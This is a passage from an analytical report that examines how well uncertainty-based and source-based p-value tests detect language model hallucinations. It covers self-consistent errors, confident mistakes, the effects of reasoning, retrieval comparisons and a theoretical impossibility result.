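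The scores can still detect hallucinations, because uncertainty and error often go together. The AUROC is about 0.65 for entropy in a single answer and about 0.89 for the combined scores of Li and colleagues. The objection matters more the more often models make errors without being uncertain.

### When the test has no power

Suppose sound and hallucinated outputs have the same distribution of scores. For a test that presumes soundness,

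power = P(p ≤ α, if the output is hallucinated)

= P(p ≤ α, if the output is sound) ≤ α.

If there are no ties and α(n + 1) is a whole number, the test's power is exactly α, so the test does no better than flagging outputs at random, and more calibration data would not help.

More often, only a share c of hallucinations look like sound outputs. The test's power is then at most cα + (1 − c). With c = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the test catches at most 71.5 per cent of hallucinations, even if the score identifies all the others.

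Scores based on repeated answers can do worse than chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. All n calibration scores are at least as large, so the p-value is (1 + n)/(n + 1) = 1, and the test accepts the answer at any alpha below 1. Combining scores does not help if they all come from the same samples. When all 20 answers are identical, each of the seven scores used by Li and colleagues takes the value that least indicates a hallucination.

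### Errors that models repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing as that answer. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

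A score based on agreement can catch a smaller share of a model's errors when more of them are self-consistent. Suppose a small model makes 20 inconsistent and 5 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 5 of each. The score must miss the 5 self-consistent errors in both cases, so it can catch at most 80 per cent of the small model's errors and 50 per cent of the larger model's.

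Tan and colleagues then measured how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two datasets:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's estimate that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
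| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same classifier, combined with one for a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because the definition doesn't require these errors to have a high token probability or to resemble correct answers in the model's internal states.

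The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that all ten samples were identical for about 12 per cent of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on a reading test. They fine-tuned the model to vary its wording, hoping that it would also vary its wrong answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy on that test rose from 0.705 to between 0.749 and 0.759.

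*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and computes a score from its logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits can carry information that entropy lacks. The paper reports better detection where semantic entropy fails. However, the score still comes from the model alone, so it would not change if an event such as the finance minister's resignation made an answer false.

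### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a child wanting help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly. The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families and had 7 to 27 billion parameters.

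Between 10 and 40 per cent of these wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. The first-token probability was at least 0.5 for about 20 per cent of the basic Mistral model's hallucinations, and at least 0.9 for about 20 per cent of the instruction-trained version's.

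Of the confident errors that Mistral made on trivia questions in either of two settings, 28 per cent occurred in both. Chance would produce an overlap of 5 per cent, so these errors were not random.

The range of 10 to 40 per cent covers only questions that the model could answer, asked in settings that Simhi and colleagues chose because they led to errors. It therefore does not estimate the share of all hallucinations that are confident.

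In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for errors of this kind. They asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. They attribute this to the record label's stronger link to Clapton in the training data, which outweighs the condition that rules him out. When they trained models further on invented people and repeated some facts more often than others, the models' preferences shifted towards the people with the more frequent facts.

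Changing the question may expose such errors more easily than asking it again. Tong and colleagues remove the question's most influential keyword and measure how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. This score reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists for which the model had the necessary facts. The method requires two candidate answers, which an ordinary chatbot question does not provide.

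### What happens if the model may say "I don't know"?

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They sorted each wrongly answered question by how the model responded to rewordings, different instructions and different sampling settings. One of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". The seven methods based on uncertainty, which received only the original question, gave these averages:

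| How the model responded to the variations | Share of wrongly answered questions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly at least once | 64% | 36% |
| Never correctly, but admitted uncertainty at least once | 32% | 31% |
| Never correctly, and never admitted uncertainty | 4% | 50% |

Kim and colleagues call the last group "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for almost the opposite, errors that change from one sample to the next.

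The detectors missed half of the most persistent errors. But these errors were rare, and the miss rate varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also criticize the detectors for giving their highest scores to the middle group, arguing that a model that admits uncertainty is not hallucinating. This criticism is only partly fair. A question belongs to the middle group if the model admitted uncertainty under any of the variations, so the model may still have answered the original question with a confident falsehood, which the detectors would be right to flag.

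### Long answers and reasoning

Reasoning before answering makes models more accurate but also more confident in the errors that remain. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC is for a score based on the probabilities of the answer options:

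| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Change in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67% → 88% | −93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 55% → 77% | −87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 91% → 98% | −72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 81% → 92% | −54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |

Wrong answers tended to have low probabilities without reasoning, but with reasoning their probabilities were about as high as those of other answers. In further experiments with open questions and summaries, methods that compare repeated answers remained more effective than those based on internal states or the model's own assessment.

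Reasoning can be worth using even when it lowers AUROC, because it can prevent many errors. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it cut Llama's errors from 95 to 23 per 1,000 questions. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch about three-quarters of the errors to leave so few undetected.

Average entropy also obscures brief uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. If 20 tokens out of 5,000 have an entropy of 1.5 and the rest average 0.1, those 20 raise the average by less than 0.006. Maximum entropy and comparisons of meaning also work poorly on long solutions, for the reasons given earlier.

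Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning, so a score may predict errors partly because it reflects length. Their score multiplies average entropy by a measure of doubt taken from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. They build this measure from words that express doubt or certainty, without using labelled errors. On three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score did better than established methods, even after they controlled for length.

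The order of the entropies may also be useful evidence. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats the uncertainty at each token as a time series and finds that the way it changes strongly predicts whether the final answer to a mathematics or logic problem is correct.

Long factual answers have a different problem, which is that one false claim often leads to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compares a model's probabilities with those of a stronger model. If δ is the difference between their log-probabilities for a token, then

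E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ).

Chakrabarti argues that scores computed from the model alone cannot detect the second term, because that term depends on the stronger model's probabilities. This dependence means the term cannot be calculated from such scores, but the scores could still be correlated with it.

The measurements are more persuasive. In long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims. The comparison leaves out true claims, so it does not show how many false claims a test would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

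### Comparing the output with a source

When a system retrieves documents before answering, a score can measure how well the answer agrees with them. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) combines three such scores. The first compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The second uses a model that estimates whether a document entails each sentence of the answer, and the third counts the words in the answer that resemble nothing in the documents.

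Sinha calibrated the cut-off on hallucinated answers, aiming to flag 95 per cent of them. In this report's terms, the null hypothesis is that the answer is hallucinated, and alpha is 0.05.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Synthetic: answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, instructed to write plausible false answers | 94.5% | 100% |
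| RAGTruth | Natural: ordinary outputs of six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Natural: biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The test flagged close to the intended share of hallucinations on every dataset, so the calibration worked. But the score was useful only for the synthetic errors, which were answers to other questions and therefore easy to recognize. A natural hallucination may differ from the source by only a date or a name.

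On HaluEval, the test accepted 5.5 per cent of the hallucinated answers and none of the correct ones. Many of the correct answers are only a few words long, which may make them less similar to a whole document than a fluent false sentence is.

The figures for natural hallucinations come from small samples. The RAGTruth test had 65 sound answers, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 77 to 94.5 per cent. WikiBio contains only about 19 sound texts, so its figure of 50 per cent is very uncertain.

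Sinha also asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its document. The model wrongly flagged 7 per cent of faithful answers and caught 67 per cent of hallucinations. The embedding score wrongly flagged about 78 per cent of faithful answers when its cut-off was set to catch the same share of hallucinations. Sinha concludes that the task can be solved through reasoning.

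The judge is clearly better, but it missed a third of the hallucinations, so it did not meet the target of catching 95 per cent. Because it gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the only way to reach that target with it would be to flag every answer, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 100 per cent.

The judge is more useful in a test whose null hypothesis is that the answer is sound. If the judge wrongly flags seven of 100 sound calibration answers, every new answer it flags gets a p-value of 8/101, or 0.079. With alpha at 0.10, the test flags all of these answers and catches about two-thirds of hallucinations, but with alpha at 0.05 it flags nothing. A graded verdict, such as the judge's probability that the answer is hallucinated, would let the tester choose a cut-off between flagging all of these answers and flagging none.

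Sinha suggests that better models produce more plausible hallucinations, which are harder to detect with embeddings. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT were tested on different tasks. On RAGTruth, the false-alarm rate was between 86 and 89 per cent for all three model families.

### A theoretical limit, and the role of labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could succeed even with unlimited time and data. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is not told which world is real. It receives statements that are true in the real world, one at a time, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it always correctly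 determines whether the model produces anything false.

They prove that a detector can recognize hallucinations if and only if it could eventually identify the real world from true statements alone. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that such identification is impossible for most collections of worlds.

In a simple example, the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The language model produces every statement, so it hallucinates unless all of them are true.

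Suppose the detector has seen statements 1 to 1,000 and keeps seeing only these. It must eventually report a hallucination, because 1,000 may be the last true statement. If statement 1,001 then appears, the same argument applies. If every statement is in fact true, someone who chooses their order can therefore make the detector raise false alarms forever.

(Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. It does not illustrate the theorem, because the smallest multiple eventually appears and reveals the number.)

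Detection becomes possible if the detector receives every statement marked true or false, because it then only has to check whether the model produces any statement marked false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds, and conclude that expert-labelled errors are essential for detection.

Neither theorem settles whether a p-value test is useful. The theorems concern whether a model ever produces a falsehood, whereas a test is applied to a single output and allows a stated rate of error. A test calibrated only on sound outputs remains valid. As noted earlier, it cannot guarantee power, and the impossibility result is consistent with this.

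The positive result is also less promising than it seems, because its detector catches a falsehood only after an expert has labelled that exact statement. A practical detector must recognize errors that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors that would take.

### Putting a better score into the same test

Defenders of p-value tests can reply that none of this evidence is about the test itself. Sinha points out that the same procedure can evaluate any proposed score, and that if a score separates sound outputs from hallucinated ones, calibration gives it a guaranteed error rate.

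Better scores exist, and many are trained on labelled errors, which can improve them. FactTest and Sinha use labelled errors only for calibration, which sets the cut-off but does not improve the score. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small models on mathematical solutions in which other models had marked the errors. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. On one benchmark, a detector with 0.6 billion parameters reached an F1 of 64 out of 100, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model.

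That detector also shows why calibration is still useful. At its standard cut-off, it flagged about 5 per cent of the tokens in sound solutions, or about ten in a solution of 200 tokens. Rejecting every solution with a flagged token would therefore reject many sound ones. A tester could instead calibrate on the highest token score in each sound solution, as E-valuator does with its ratios.

A tester can also add a source-based score to the combined test by Li and colleagues, which could then flag an error that the model repeats in all 20 samples. But the other seven p-values would be 1 for such an error, so the new score's p-value alone would have to meet the first threshold, which is at most 0.0046 with eight scores and alpha at 0.10.

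The reply is therefore correct, but it implies that the p-value adds no evidence about truth. A better score also removes some of the tests' original appeal, because it requires a second model, a reliable source or labelled errors.

### The models in these studies

Most of the evidence comes from small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Kim and colleagues published their study in October 2026, but the two models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The newest models Villani and colleagues tested are from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. Min and colleagues used GPT-5 to label errors, but the solutions they examined came from GPT-4o mini.

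None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Şenol's study included GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet but did not calibrate a test.

Trends in older models suggest that the test's power could be lower for newer ones. Self-consistent errors were no rarer in larger models, reasoning reduced entropy even for wrong answers, and Gemma 2's hallucinations had slightly higher certainty with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion. But these trends come from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and newer training methods could make models show more or less uncertainty. A company using such a test on a current model would have to measure the test's power on that model's errors.
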